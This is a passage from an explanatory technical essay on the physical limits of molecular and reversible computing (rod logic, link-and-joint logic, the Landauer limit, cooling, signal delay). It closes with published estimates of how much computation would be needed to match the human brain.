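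The gates would be much smaller than those on a printed chip. Rintamaki treats a gate on a 2024 chip as a cube 24 nanometres wide, which has about 860 times the volume of one of Drexler's gates. He describes the difference as one or two factors of ten, but by his own figures it is nearer three. He gives the energy to switch a modern gate as about 10^-18 joules, so Drexler's would use tens of thousands of times less energy if the friction estimates held.

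### Links and joints instead of sliding rods

In *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (2018), Merkle, Freitas and colleagues proposed a mechanical computer with almost no sliding parts. It is built from links, which are stiff bars, and rotary joints, which are hinges that turn in one plane. Earlier mechanical computers needed a mixture of plates, gears, springs and clutches, partly because memory seemed to require parts that disconnect from one another, but in this design all the parts stay connected.

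The basic unit is a frame with two side bars of equal length. Each side bar stands on a fixed hinge, and a crossbar joins their tops. The frame can stand upright, which represents a 0, or lean to the right, which represents a 1.

A "lock" consists of two frames joined by a connecting bar that is as long as the side bars. When both frames are upright, the connecting bar is parallel to all the side bars, and either frame can lean. When one frame leans, the connecting bar tilts with it and is no longer parallel to the other frame's side bars. Pushing that other frame would then pull its crossbar along two different arcs, so the frame jams. Both frames can be at 0, or either one can be at 1, but they can never both be at 1.

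The other main mechanism, a "balance", resembles the beam of a pair of scales, with a hinge at each end and one in the middle. To make a decision, the machine uses a balance with a lock at each end. The data move one frame in one of the locks, which jams that end of the balance. The clock then pushes the middle of the beam, and the free end moves. The answer is which end moved, and it passes to the next lock. The design uses two links for each bit, one that moves for a 0 and another that moves for a 1. Merkle and colleagues show how to build a NAND gate and the other standard gates from these mechanisms.

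The memory is a chain of cells. Each cell has two input locks, a balance, and an output lock. The clock pushes the cells in turn, and each copies its bit to the next cell before going blank. Four cells with a four-phase clock can hold one bit by passing it along. If the clock runs backward, the bit travels backward too, so the computer can undo its steps instead of erasing their results. The design therefore suits reversible computing, in which the Landauer limit does not apply to each step.

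The friction figures are extraordinarily low. At 100 million cycles a second, Merkle and colleagues calculate that one joint turning through about a radian (57 degrees) loses 2.4 × 10^-27 joules. A complete lock loses about ten times as much. Even that is more than 100,000 times less than the heat energy kT at room temperature. The loss from this kind of friction is proportional to speed, so a slower machine loses less on each operation:

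energy lost per operation × time per operation ≈ 10^-34 joule-seconds

But friction in the joints is only one way to lose energy. Merkle and colleagues describe part of a gate with 120,695 atoms, and suppose that half its mass swings back and forth by ten nanometres at 100 million cycles a second. The moving half would have a top speed of about 6.3 metres a second and a kinetic energy (½mv²) of about 1.8 × 10^-20 joules, some 700,000 times the friction loss in a lock. The clock has to supply this energy whenever the parts speed up and recover it whenever they slow down. If it failed to recover even one part in a thousand, the loss would be hundreds of times larger than the friction loss. Merkle and colleagues acknowledge that the machine must avoid other losses, and suggest that the clock could store and release energy, but they leave the design of the clock system to other work.

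*Simulation of reversible molecular mechanical logic gates and circuits* (Seet, Ouldridge and Doye, 2022) describes mechanical gates as naturally suited to reversible computing, except for their relatively large size and mass. In the link-and-joint design, the 120,695-atom piece measures about 27 by 32 by 7 nanometres, nearly 400 times the volume of a rod-logic gate. A million such pieces would fill a cube about 1.8 micrometres wide, not counting the rest of each gate. The design is much less compact than Drexler's and somewhat slower, but it uses less energy.

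The logic of the link-and-joint design rests on geometry, and a reader can check it by hand. The energy claims rely on simulation. The friction figure comes from an earlier study, by two of the team and another colleague, of a single rotor in its housing. Merkle and colleagues warn that attaching the rotor to long links could change the drag, and that neighbouring rotors could affect each other. They used chemistry software to calculate the stiffness of a joint. Nobody has made such a joint, so its friction has not been measured.

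### Switches made of single molecules

Molecular electronics would keep the advantage of using electrons, which are light and fast. It would replace each printed transistor or diode with a molecule, and connect these with other molecules that act as wires. In a 1996 review for MITRE, an American research organisation, Opiteck, Goldhaber-Gordon and Ellenbogen expected computers with parts of this size to be up to 10,000 times denser than the smallest microcomputers of the time. Chip-makers have since achieved much of that increase by printing smaller transistors.

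By 1999 experimenters had demonstrated molecular wires and molecular diodes. A diode lets current pass more easily in one direction than the other, and one way to make a molecular diode is to join a chemical group that gives up electrons readily to one that attracts them. Designers then combined these parts into logic circuits on paper and used quantum-mechanical calculations to predict how the diodes would behave.

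However, diodes alone make a poor computer. They can form AND and OR gates, but they cannot turn a 1 into a 0. Each one also weakens the signal, so after several stages a 1 becomes hard to tell from a 0. A large circuit needs something that restores the signal, as a transistor does. It also needs good contacts, because the current through a molecule depends heavily on how its ends attach to the metal. Uncertainties like these led Drexler to analyse rods. Molecular switches may well be better than rods, but the rod-logic calculations cannot show this.

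### Errors, damage and wear

Heat can shake a rod or a link far enough to cause a wrong result. As with the positioning arm, the chance of a mistake falls very steeply as parts become stiffer:

error rate ≈ e^(-k_s d² / 2kT)

Here k_s is again the stiffness, and d is the displacement that causes an error. Drexler designed his rods for an error rate of 10^-12. A rod would have to move about seven times as far out of place as it typically does to cause an error.

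If an error rate of one in a trillion applies to each gate in each cycle, a million gates running at a billion cycles a second will make about a thousand mistakes a second. Merkle (1991), in *Reliability of nanocomputers*, replied that 10^-12 was only a design objective, and easy to improve. Doubling the size of every part doubles the stiffness and therefore the exponent in the formula. That alone lowers the rate to 10^-24, or one mistake in about thirty years for the whole processor. The permitted displacement d also doubles, which lowers the rate much further. Cooling the machine to 77 kelvin with liquid nitrogen would lower the original design's error rate to below 10^-40. Shorter rods with fewer inputs would also help, because they stretch less.

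Merkle's answer is convincing for thermal noise, but using larger parts to improve reliability makes the machine bulkier and slower. Parts twice as wide are eight times as heavy and have further to move. A designer who keeps making everything larger and slower will eventually get a machine that works, but it also has to beat a printed chip. Designers could double the width of every part three times and still have gates smaller in volume than Rintamaki's estimate for 2024. However, the rods are slower than a printed chip even before they are enlarged.

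Radiation is a different problem, because it can break a part permanently. Natural background radiation deposits roughly a thousandth of a joule in each kilogram of matter every year, or about 0.6 electronvolts a year in a processor with a mass of 10^-16 kilograms. A damaging event takes some tens of electronvolts, so a processor would suffer one perhaps every fifty to a hundred years. But a cubic centimetre filled with 16 trillion processors would suffer thousands of damaging events a second, and lose one or two per cent of its processors each year.

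A computer with that many processors can easily spare a few per cent, provided it can detect which ones to stop using. Drexler assumed that failures would come quickly and be easy to detect, but Rintamaki argues that a damaged part might give wrong answers only occasionally. Rintamaki recommends long periods of testing, as well as spare parts and internal sensors, which take up some of the space saved by the small gates.

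Wear should get worse as machines shrink, because small parts have less material to lose. Drexler identified bearings as a special concern for this reason, but Merkle and colleagues expect molecular machines to have "zero wear". Their joints turn about a chemical bond, which either holds or breaks. In their example, the greatest force on the moving parts is about 3.6 piconewtons, while breaking a bond between two carbon atoms takes around 6,000. This margin is reassuring, but at a billion cycles a second, the joint would turn more than 3 × 10^16 times in a year. No experiment has tested a diamond-like joint for anything like that long.

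### Memory and the complete machine

Ten thousand registers hold only 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes, which is about a page of text, so the processor would have to keep nearly everything else in a separate memory. Freitas describes two kinds of memory. Registers in a three-dimensional array would store about 10^7 bits per cubic micrometre, and the machine could read them at about 10^10 bits a second. A tape that stores bits in the arrangement of its hydrogen and fluorine atoms would be a thousand times denser, but the machine could read only about 10^9 bits a second.

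A billion bytes would fit into slightly less than a cubic micrometre of tape, but the machine would have to wind the tape to find a particular item. With all the data on one tape, reading from end to end would take eight seconds, long enough for the processor to carry out eight billion instructions. Many short tapes would shorten the wait, but each would need its own reading mechanism. The register array avoids winding, but to hold the same billion bytes it would fill a cube about nine micrometres wide, more than 10,000 times the volume of the processor. A machine that needed a lot of quickly accessible memory would therefore be mostly memory, and far fewer than 16 trillion processors would fit into a cubic centimetre.

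Nobody has built a complete molecular processor of either mechanical design, or simulated one atom by atom. Drexler's would contain about five billion atoms, judging by its mass, some 40,000 times as many as the piece of a gate that Merkle and colleagues describe. Simulations of moving atoms usually advance by about a femtosecond (a millionth of a nanosecond) at a time, so simulating one clock cycle of about a nanosecond would take about a million steps, each covering every atom. Seet and colleagues instead simulated gates and small circuits, treating each part as a rigid body rather than a collection of atoms. The online lab notes *rod logic* cover ways to model and simulate larger systems of rods, but experimental tests are outside their scope.

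Experiments have come closest to such a computer with individual devices. According to Freitas, researchers made a mechanical latch about 50 nanometres across in 1996 and moved it back and forth with an atomic force microscope. At a much larger scale, engineers at the University of Minnesota made sliding logic gates from parts about 30 micrometres wide in 1990, and *Material Logic*, a feasibility study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, explored 3D-printing mechanical gates into the structure of a material.

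Merkle and colleagues estimate that ordinary methods for making microscopic machines could put the equivalent of 2,200 transistors on a piece of silicon 2.8 centimetres square, enough to match the Intel 4004, a 1971 processor for early pocket calculators. Building such a device would test whether thousands of locks and balances can work together without jamming. Measuring the friction between molecular parts, on which the energy figures depend, would still require an experiment at the molecular scale.

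## How heat, noise and signal delay limit a molecular computer

A cubic centimetre of rod-logic processors would give off nearly a million watts with all of them running, so heat would limit the design long before space did. Better engineering can reduce the heat from friction and electrical resistance, but physics sets a minimum on the heat produced by erasing information.

### The least heat from erasing one bit

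To erase a bit is to set it to 0 whatever it was before. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that this must release heat. The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, gives a short version of the argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Before the erasure, the memory could be in either of two states. Afterwards it can be in only one.
2. The laws that govern particles never turn two different starting states of a whole system into the same final state. The difference between the old 0 and the old 1 must therefore survive somewhere.
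3. If it does not survive in another readable bit, it goes into the random motion of the surrounding molecules, and doubles the number of states they might be in.
4. Entropy is Boltzmann's constant k times the natural logarithm of the number of possible states, so doubling that number adds k ln 2.
5. At temperature T, adding that much entropy takes at least kT ln 2 of heat.

Michael Frank, in *Physical Limits of Computing*, gives the value of k ln 2 as 9.57 × 10^-24 joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin the Landauer limit is therefore:

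9.57 × 10^-24 × 300 ≈ 2.87 × 10^-21 joules

The ball in Drexler's register leads to the same number. As it bounces along its channel, it presses on the ends like a very thin gas, and slowly squeezing this gas into half the channel takes kT ln 2 of work, all of which becomes heat.

The mathematician John von Neumann had guessed that every operation in a computer must release at least this much heat. Landauer showed that this is true only of operations that lose information. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, a sceptical 2014 review, notes that experimenters confirmed his principle in 2012.

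### Why reliable switches use more

The Landauer limit covers only the act of erasing. A switch also has to hold its state while heat shakes it, so there must be an energy barrier between its 0 and its 1. The chance that heat carries it over a barrier of height E, each time it has the opportunity, is roughly:

error rate ≈ e^(-E / kT)

With a barrier of only kT ln 2, the probability of error is one half. Drexler's design target of one error in 10^12 requires a barrier of about 28 kT. A machine that switched 10^20 times a second and made no mistakes for ten years would need about 66 kT. Real parts also vary, so a sensible working figure is 100 kT, or about 4 × 10^-19 joules, which is about 144 times the Landauer limit.

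Ordinary switches turn the energy of the barrier between their states into heat whenever they change state, which accounts for most of the gap between their energy use and the theoretical minimum. Speed adds little. *Adiabatic computing for optimal thermodynamic efficiency of information processing* (2023) reports that erasing a bit quickly, in a memory with very little friction, raises the minimum only from 0.69 kT to 1 kT.

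Accepting more mistakes does not save much either. *Designing Memory Bits with Dissipation lower than the Landauer's Bound* (2018) gives the least heat for an erasure that succeeds with probability p:

heat ≥ kT [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

If one erasure in a hundred fails, the minimum heat per erasure falls by about 8 per cent. Raising the failure rate to one in ten cuts the heat by nearly half, but few programs would work with that many errors.

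### What twenty watts could pay for

The human brain uses about 20 watts, which makes a convenient budget for a machine. At the Landauer limit, it would pay for this many erasures each second:

20 ÷ (2.87 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21

To convert bit erasures into floating-point operations, we need to know how many bits each operation erases. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, estimates that an operation on N-bit numbers erases about N bits in an ideal design and N log N in a more realistic one. For 32-bit numbers, that is between 32 and 160 bits, taking the logarithm to base 2.

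The same calculation works for existing switches. Takahashi puts the switching energy of a modern computer at about 10^-17 joules. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) cites an industry projection that the energy of a typical logic signal in CMOS, the standard type of chip circuit, will stop falling at around 2 × 10^-16 joules by about 2030. The two figures probably differ because a signal has to charge a wire as well as a switch.

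| Energy per bit lost | Bits per second on 20 watts | FLOP/s, losing 160 to 32 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit, 2.87 × 10^-21 J | 7 × 10^21 | 4 × 10^19 to 2 × 10^20 |
| 100 kT, 4 × 10^-19 J | 5 × 10^19 | 3 × 10^17 to 1.5 × 10^18 |
| Modern switch (Takahashi), 10^-17 J | 2 × 10^18 | 1.3 × 10^16 to 6 × 10^16 |
| Projected signal (Sandia), 2 × 10^-16 J | 10^17 | 6 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 |

All of these speeds are too high for an ordinary circuit, which erases far more than 160 bits in a multiplication. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. Multiplying two of them by the schoolbook method takes 576 one-bit products, which the circuit must then add, and most of the gates involved erase information. If each multiplication erased 2,000 bits, 20 watts would support only about 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s at 100 kT a bit. Memory and communication would also use some of that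 power.

The comparison between rows is more reliable than the speeds themselves. A molecular computer that still erased its intermediate results, dissipating 100 kT for each, would be about 500 times as efficient as the conventional chips projected for 2030. That gain is large, but far smaller than the millionfold improvements people often associate with nanotechnology.

Conventional chips may not get closer to the Landauer limit by themselves, either. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) reports that computers doubled their energy efficiency every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, and calculates that processors could reach the limit within 18 years if the trend continued. The calculation assumes that every transistor discards a bit on every cycle. If the projection that Sandia cites is right, the trend will end with signal energies still about 70,000 times the limit.

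### Computing without erasing

Only lost information has to produce heat, so a computer could in principle avoid the Landauer limit by not losing any. An AND gate loses information because three of its four possible input pairs give a 0, so the inputs can't be recovered from a 0 alone. A reversible gate keeps enough information in its outputs to recover the inputs.

Lloyd's example is a gate with three inputs. It passes the first two through unchanged and flips the third only when the first two are both 1. If the third input is 0, the third output is the AND of the first two. The gate is reversible because passing the three outputs through it again restores the original inputs. In 1973, Charles Bennett of IBM showed that any computation can be done in reversible steps.

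Such gates leave unwanted bits behind, and erasing them would produce the heat that the gates avoid. The standard remedy is to run the program forward, copy the answer into blank memory, and then run the program backward to return the unwanted bits to their starting values. This roughly doubles the number of steps and requires extra memory to hold those bits until they are reset. It also avoids erasure only temporarily. *Time, Space, and Energy in Reversible Computing* explains that a computer with limited memory must eventually erase old records to make room for new ones.

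*Reversibility and Adiabatic Computation* stresses that a reversible program does not guarantee a cool machine. The hardware must also change state gradually. When an ordinary chip connects a wire to its power supply, the voltage jumps, and about half of the energy drawn from the supply immediately turns into heat. If the voltage rises gradually instead, the loss is inversely proportional to the time taken, and the circuit can later return most of the stored energy. Engineers call this adiabatic operation.

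So the main drawback is slower computation. Hannah Earley, the chief technology officer of the reversible-computing company Vaire, told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts the energy to a quarter. This makes sense if she means energy per second, because each operation loses half as much energy and the chip does half as many operations per second. Two chips at half speed can then do the work of one for half the power. By the same rule, cutting the power a thousandfold without reducing total output would take a thousand times as many chips, each running at a thousandth of the speed.

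This tradeoff suits work that divides into many parts but not a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last, so reversible computing would do more for a large population of machine minds than for a single very fast one. Molecular switches are fast enough to allow some slowing, though. A rod that took 100 nanoseconds to switch instead of 100 picoseconds would still be about 10,000 times faster than a nerve cell, which takes around a millisecond to fire.

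A reversible switch still needs an energy barrier of perhaps 100 kT to hold its state against noise. The machine can recover this energy, but it would have to recover more than 99.3 per cent to lose less than the Landauer limit on each operation. Correcting an error also releases heat, because it means erasing the record of the error, which releases at least kT ln 2 per bit. This heat is negligible if errors are rare. A machine that did 10^20 operations a second and made one error in 10^12 would need less than a trillionth of a watt for this erasure at the limit. The extra circuits that find the errors would use much more power.

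### What reversible chips have achieved

Frank and a colleague built general-purpose reversible processors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1990s, according to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms*. Sandia's researchers have since invented a family of CMOS circuits that the laboratory describes as perfectly adiabatic, and have designed and made a test chip.

The best-known recent example is Ice River, a chip that Frank helped to develop at Vaire. It combines reversible logic with a resonator, a circuit that swings the voltage up and down like a pendulum and takes energy back on each swing. In May 2025 the company announced a 50 per cent energy saving (Kahn 2025, *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for AI*). By August the figure for a fair comparison was lower, with the chip using around 30 per cent less energy than a traditional chip doing the same computations, according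 to Science News' *Low power, high tech*.

Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports "energy-recovery factors" of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, with data moving at 500 megahertz. If these are ratios of ordinary energy use to the chip's, they represent savings of 44 and 29 per cent. The adder is the better guide to computing, since capacitors only store charge. All of these results come from the chip's makers. In *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy*, Earley told eeNews Europe that they had deliberately kept the logic simple and put more effort into the resonator.

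Vaire aims to build an AI processor nearly 4,000 times as efficient as a conventional one, according to eeNews Europe's *Vaire co-founders discuss adiabatic reversible computing*. Ice River shows that a reversible chip can save energy overall, even after counting the energy its resonator uses, but a factor of 1.41 is very little evidence about whether a factor of 4,000 is possible. In *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, DeBenedictis (2026) writes that earlier demonstrations have not scaled to commercially relevant systems. He proposes a way to convert conventional designs into equivalent reversible ones, using inductors that store energy in the motion of electrons.

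The 2014 review doubted that reversible logic would help ordinary chips much, because they lose 30 to 60 per cent of their energy in wires and the amplifiers that boost signals along them. If that loss stayed the same, even perfect logic gates would at most roughly triple a chip's efficiency. This is a strong objection to making only the gates reversible, but a weaker one to a design that also charges and discharges its wires gradually, as an adiabatic chip must do for at least some of its wires.

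Superconductors, which carry current without resistance, have come much closer to the limit. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that flips using an estimated five times the minimum energy. It works at about 4 kelvin (-269 °C), and cooling it offsets much of its claimed millionfold advantage over today's chips.

The Landauer limit is 75 times lower at 4 kelvin than at 300, but pumping heat from 4 kelvin up to 300 multiplies it by 75, even with a perfect refrigerator. A bit operation that releases five times the limit at 4 kelvin therefore releases at least five times the room-temperature limit into the room, and with real refrigerators the figure is several times higher. That would still be far less heat than an ordinary chip releases, but cooling alone cannot get a computer under the room-temperature limit.

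### Getting the heat out

Drexler planned to cool his machines with "fractal plumbing", large pipes that branch into finer and finer ones, as blood vessels do. Freitas describes the coolant as tiny capsules of ice in a light, runny liquid. Each cubic centimetre of ice absorbs 306 joules as it melts, about seven times what the same volume of water absorbs when it warms by ten degrees.

A slide on revcomp.info, *Entropy transport (cooling) technologies*, lists this system as removing 10 kilowatts per square centimetre of surface. A cube one centimetre wide has six square centimetres of surface, so the system could remove at most about 60 kilowatts from it. To absorb that much heat, nearly 200 cubic centimetres of ice would have to pass through the cube and melt every second.

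Better switches alone would not solve the cooling problem. *Reversibility and Adiabatic Computation* finds that a cubic centimetre with 10^18 gates running at a gigahertz would give off about three million watts even if each operation released only the theoretical minimum of heat. That is fifty times what the cooling system could remove, and a hundred times as many gates would fit at Drexler's size. The densest molecular computers would therefore need reversible logic, or most of their parts would have to be idle most of the time.

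Making the machine larger makes cooling harder. Doubling the width of a cube gives it eight times as many processors but only four times the surface through which heat can leave. Each processor must then run at half the power, or the designer must spread the processors out.

By these figures, Drexler's fast brain could still work, but it would have to be something like the size of a large cooking pot rather than a mug. A machine that did what a brain does a million times faster, with the same energy per operation, would need a million times 20 watts, or 20 megawatts, enough for more than ten thousand homes. To shed this heat at 10 kilowatts per square centimetre, it would need 2,000 square centimetres of surface, which is a cube about 18 centimetres wide. Drexler's mug-sized block, at fifteen megawatts, has perhaps a quarter of the surface it would need at this rate.

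A more efficient machine would need less power, but only down to a limit. Takahashi assumes that the brain does about 10^16 calculations a second on 10 watts, or 10^-15 joules per calculation. To run a million times faster on the same 10 watts, a machine would have to use 10^-21 joules per calculation, which is less than the energy needed to erase a single bit. At 100 kT per bit and 160 bits per calculation, it would need about 660 kilowatts. A conventional molecular computer could therefore perhaps run a million times faster than the brain, but it would need far more power.

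### Why a larger machine thinks less as a unit

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. The distance it can cover in one clock cycle shrinks as the clock gets faster:

| Clock speed | Distance light travels in one cycle |
|---|---|
| 1 gigahertz | 30 centimetres |
| 10 gigahertz | 3 centimetres |
| 1,000 gigahertz | 0.3 millimetres |

Waiting for a reply halves the distance a signal can usefully cover in a given time, because the request and the reply must each make the trip. Signals in wires are also slower than light, and mechanical signals are much slower still. Mechanical signals travel at about the speed of sound, roughly 18 kilometres a second in diamond, so they cover only 18 micrometres in a nanosecond. A push on one side of a one-centimetre block would take more than 500 nanoseconds to reach the other side. A large mechanical computer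 would therefore need electrical or optical links between its distant parts.

DeBenedictis, in *Taking ASCI Supercomputing to the End Game*, an earlier report for Sandia, worked out what this means for large simulations. In each round, every processor updates its own region, and then all of them share a result before any can continue. For a cube of width L, the sharing takes at least:

time ≥ 2√3 × L ÷ c

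where c is the speed of light. This is the time light takes to go from one corner to the opposite one and back, and for a cube a metre wide it is about 12 nanoseconds. Delay is a reason to make the computer small, and cooling is a reason to make it large, so the best size is the smallest that the available technology can cool. If the problem grows eightfold, the machine becomes twice as wide and each round takes about twice as long. DeBenedictis expected conventional logic to reach its end at somewhere between 10^18 and 10^21 FLOP/s on problems of this kind.

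A fast mind would face similar delays. Takahashi attributes the brain's response time of about 100 milliseconds to its size and the speed of its nerve signals. A machine a million times faster would respond in 100 nanoseconds, during which light travels 30 metres. If each response needed a hundred messages to cross the machine one after another, the machine could be no more than 30 centimetres wide. Signal delay therefore does not rule out Drexler's fast brain, even if it is the size of a cooking pot.

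Signal delay limits a fast mind much more if it is spread around the world. Light would take about 0.13 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth and back along the surface, which would feel like about a day and a half to a mind running a million times faster than a human's. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (Scharf and Witkowski, 2023) mentions an extreme case, a "Dyson brain" built around a star. If it were as wide as the Earth's orbit, a signal would take about 17 minutes to cross it, or more than thirty years at the same subjective speed.

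The parts of such a machine could still do useful work, but they would have to act on their own most of the time and exchange results later. Takahashi considers whether a machine could get round the problem by placing copies of itself where it needs to act and having each copy predict what the others will do. He thinks this would help only up to a point, because the copies still have to agree. When a link between them fails, each copy must either wait for an update or risk acting on outdated information. Adding distant hardware increases the system's total computing power, but past a certain size the system behaves more like an organisation than a single fast mind.

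### Lloyd's limits for a kilogram of matter

Lloyd asked how fast any computer could possibly be, whatever its parts. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs at least a time πħ/2E to change from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. This puts a ceiling on the number of operations per second:

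speed ≤ 2E / πħ

Dividing the energy among more processors does not change the maximum total number of operations per second. Lloyd supposed that a one-kilogram computer could use all the energy in its mass, which by E = mc² is about 9 × 10^16 joules. It could then perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. He estimated that it could store at most about 2 × 10^31 bits in a volume of one litre.

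To use all of its energy, Lloyd's machine would have to turn its matter into radiation at more than half a billion degrees, and he compared its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. It could make no more than one error in 10^10 operations without overheating. Even at that rate, removing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the output of the Sun.

He had some reason to think the limits were relevant, because small quantum computers had already flipped bits as fast as the formula allows for the energy used. But that energy was tiny, since nearly all of the machines' energy stayed locked in the mass of their atoms, and the machines had fewer than ten quantum bits. These results confirm the formula but are not progress toward building a machine that runs on the energy of its whole mass.

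A kilogram of Drexler's processors, all running at once, would do about 10^25 operations a second. Lloyd's limit is more than 10^25 times higher, though Drexler's design is one of the most ambitious anyone has worked out. The limit would not rule out that design or a version a trillion times faster, so it doesn't help an engineer decide whether either could be built.

Lloyd also estimated that a kilogram of ordinary solid matter, with one bit stored on each atomic nucleus, could perform about 10^40 operations a second. This assumes complete control over some 10^25 nuclei and almost no waste heat. If each operation erased one bit at the Landauer limit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off about 3 × 10^19 watts, more than a hundred times the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

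## How the human brain compares as a computer

A molecular computer that ran on 20 watts, as the brain does, and used 100 kT to erase each bit could do at most about 10^18 FLOP/s. Nobody knows for certain whether that is more than a brain can do. Brains don't do floating-point arithmetic, so researchers ask how many FLOP/s a computer would need to perform every mental task a brain can, given the right software.

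For the Open Philanthropy report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) surveyed published estimates, added his own and consulted more than 30 experts. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, presented his numbers as back-of-the-envelope calculations in a field with no consensus.

### Counting signals at the synapses

The brain has about 100 billion neurons. A neuron that receives enough input fires, which means that it sends an electrical pulse, or spike, down a long fibre called an axon. The axon branches and meets other neurons at junctions called synapses, where the spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron. Some synapses have a stronger effect than others, and learning changes their strengths. In the simplest model, each spike that reaches a synapse costs the computer one addition, because the receiving neuron adds the strength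 of that synapse to a running total. The estimate is then a multiplication:

FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

Carlsmith takes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, and 1 to 100 FLOP per spike:

low: 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s

high: 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s

The allowance of 100 FLOP covers details that a single addition leaves out, such as how each signal rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. A similar allowance covers several models of learning.

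The computer must also calculate when each neuron fires. The brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but a program may have to update each neuron a thousand times a second, while a synapse receives a spike only once a second or less. Simulating the neurons' firing therefore takes about the same amount of computation as simulating the synapses. For the whole brain, the crudest models of firing need about 10^13 FLOP/s, while the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a standard set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, needs about 10^17.

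Older estimates used the same multiplication with much higher firing rates. Bostrom's upper figure in 1998 was 2.5 × 10^17, based on 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. An average of 100 signals a second is almost certainly too high. In 2003 Peter Lennie calculated that if neurons averaged just 1.8 spikes a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. At one spike a second, Bostrom's result falls to 2.5 × 10^15.

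### Scaling up from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers understand its job better than that of most other parts of the nervous system. It sends its results to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. In Moravec's experience with robot vision, detecting an edge or a movement in one small patch of an image took about 100 calculations. He assumed that the retina does this ten times a second for each fibre:

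10^6 fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10^9 calculations per second

By his figures, the brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina. He rounded this to 100,000 and estimated that the brain performs 10^14 calculations per second.

But the retina does more than detect edges and movement. It anticipates where a moving object will be, adapts to huge changes in brightness, and helps suppress the blur when the eyes jump. Researchers have since trained artificial neural networks to predict the spikes that leave a retina. Scaled up to a whole retina, these networks would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so this approach gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain.

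Carlsmith treats the higher numbers as weak evidence, with good reason. Image-recognition networks that take in larger, full-colour pictures use about 10^10 FLOP/s. They do some of what a retina does and many other things, which suggests that the spike-predicting networks are much bigger than they need to be.

### Working back from energy

In 1989 Merkle started from the brain's power supply. A spike uses energy as it travels, so the power available for signalling limits the total distance that all spikes can cover each second. Multiplying this distance by the number of synapses along each millimetre gives the number of synaptic operations:

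operations per second = power ÷ energy per millimetre × synapses per millimetre

Merkle estimates that the brain performs 2 × 10^15 operations per second, assuming that it uses 10 watts for signalling, that a spike uses 5 × 10^-15 joules per millimetre travelled, and that there is one synapse per millimetre. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses in total, each would receive an average of 2 to 20 spikes a second, which is more than Lennie's energy budget allows. Merkle probably underestimated the energy each spike uses, and a higher figure would lower his result.

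Energy also limits ordinary computation in the brain. At the Landauer limit, 20 watts would allow at most 7 × 10^21 bit erasures a second. Anders Sandberg published a maximum of 1.6 × 10^22 in 2016, but he used a value for the Landauer limit that was less than half the correct one.

### Counting what a simulation would need

In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computing a simulation would take at different levels of detail. They multiplied the number of things to simulate by the FLOP needed to update each one and by the number of updates per second. For a network of spiking neurons, with 10^15 synapses, 10 FLOP per update and a thousand updates a second, this comes to 10^19 FLOP/s. Their table has 10^18, a discrepancy Carlsmith points out.

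A simulation that included the chemistry inside each cell would need about 10^25 FLOP/s, and one that followed the random behaviour of single molecules would need 10^43. Most participants at a workshop on brain emulation, who were not a random sample of neuroscientists, thought the necessary detail lay somewhere between the spiking network and the cell chemistry.

Kurzweil used several of these methods. In 1999 he multiplied 10^14 connections by 200 calculations a second. In 2005 he scaled up from models of hearing and of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. He also gave a much higher figure for simulating a particular person's mind, assuming a thousand calculations for every signal at a synapse.

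| Estimate | Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | scaling up from the retina | 10^14 |
| Merkle, 1989 | energy per spike | 2 × 10^15 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | synapses and firing rates | 10^14 to 10^17 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | synapses and firing rates | 2 × 10^16 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | scaling up from brain regions | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | simulating a personality | up to 10^19 |
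| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | simulation at various levels of detail | 10^15 to 10^43 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | synapses, firing and learning | 10^13 to 10^17 |

### Why the estimates differ so much

Most of the variation in the estimates comes from the level of detail being simulated. Sandberg and Bostrom's highest estimate is the computing power needed to simulate the brain's molecules, whether or not those molecules matter to thought. A machine can do what brains do without simulating them, just as a copy of a calculator can work without reproducing the atoms in the original's buttons.

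Estimates of the brain's computing power also depend on smaller choices. Assuming that neurons fire 100 times a second instead of once raises the estimate a hundredfold. A program that updates every synapse each millisecond, even when no spike has arrived, needs 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s at just one FLOP per update. Estimates also use different units, such as "calculations", bits and synaptic operations, and none of these is exactly a FLOP.

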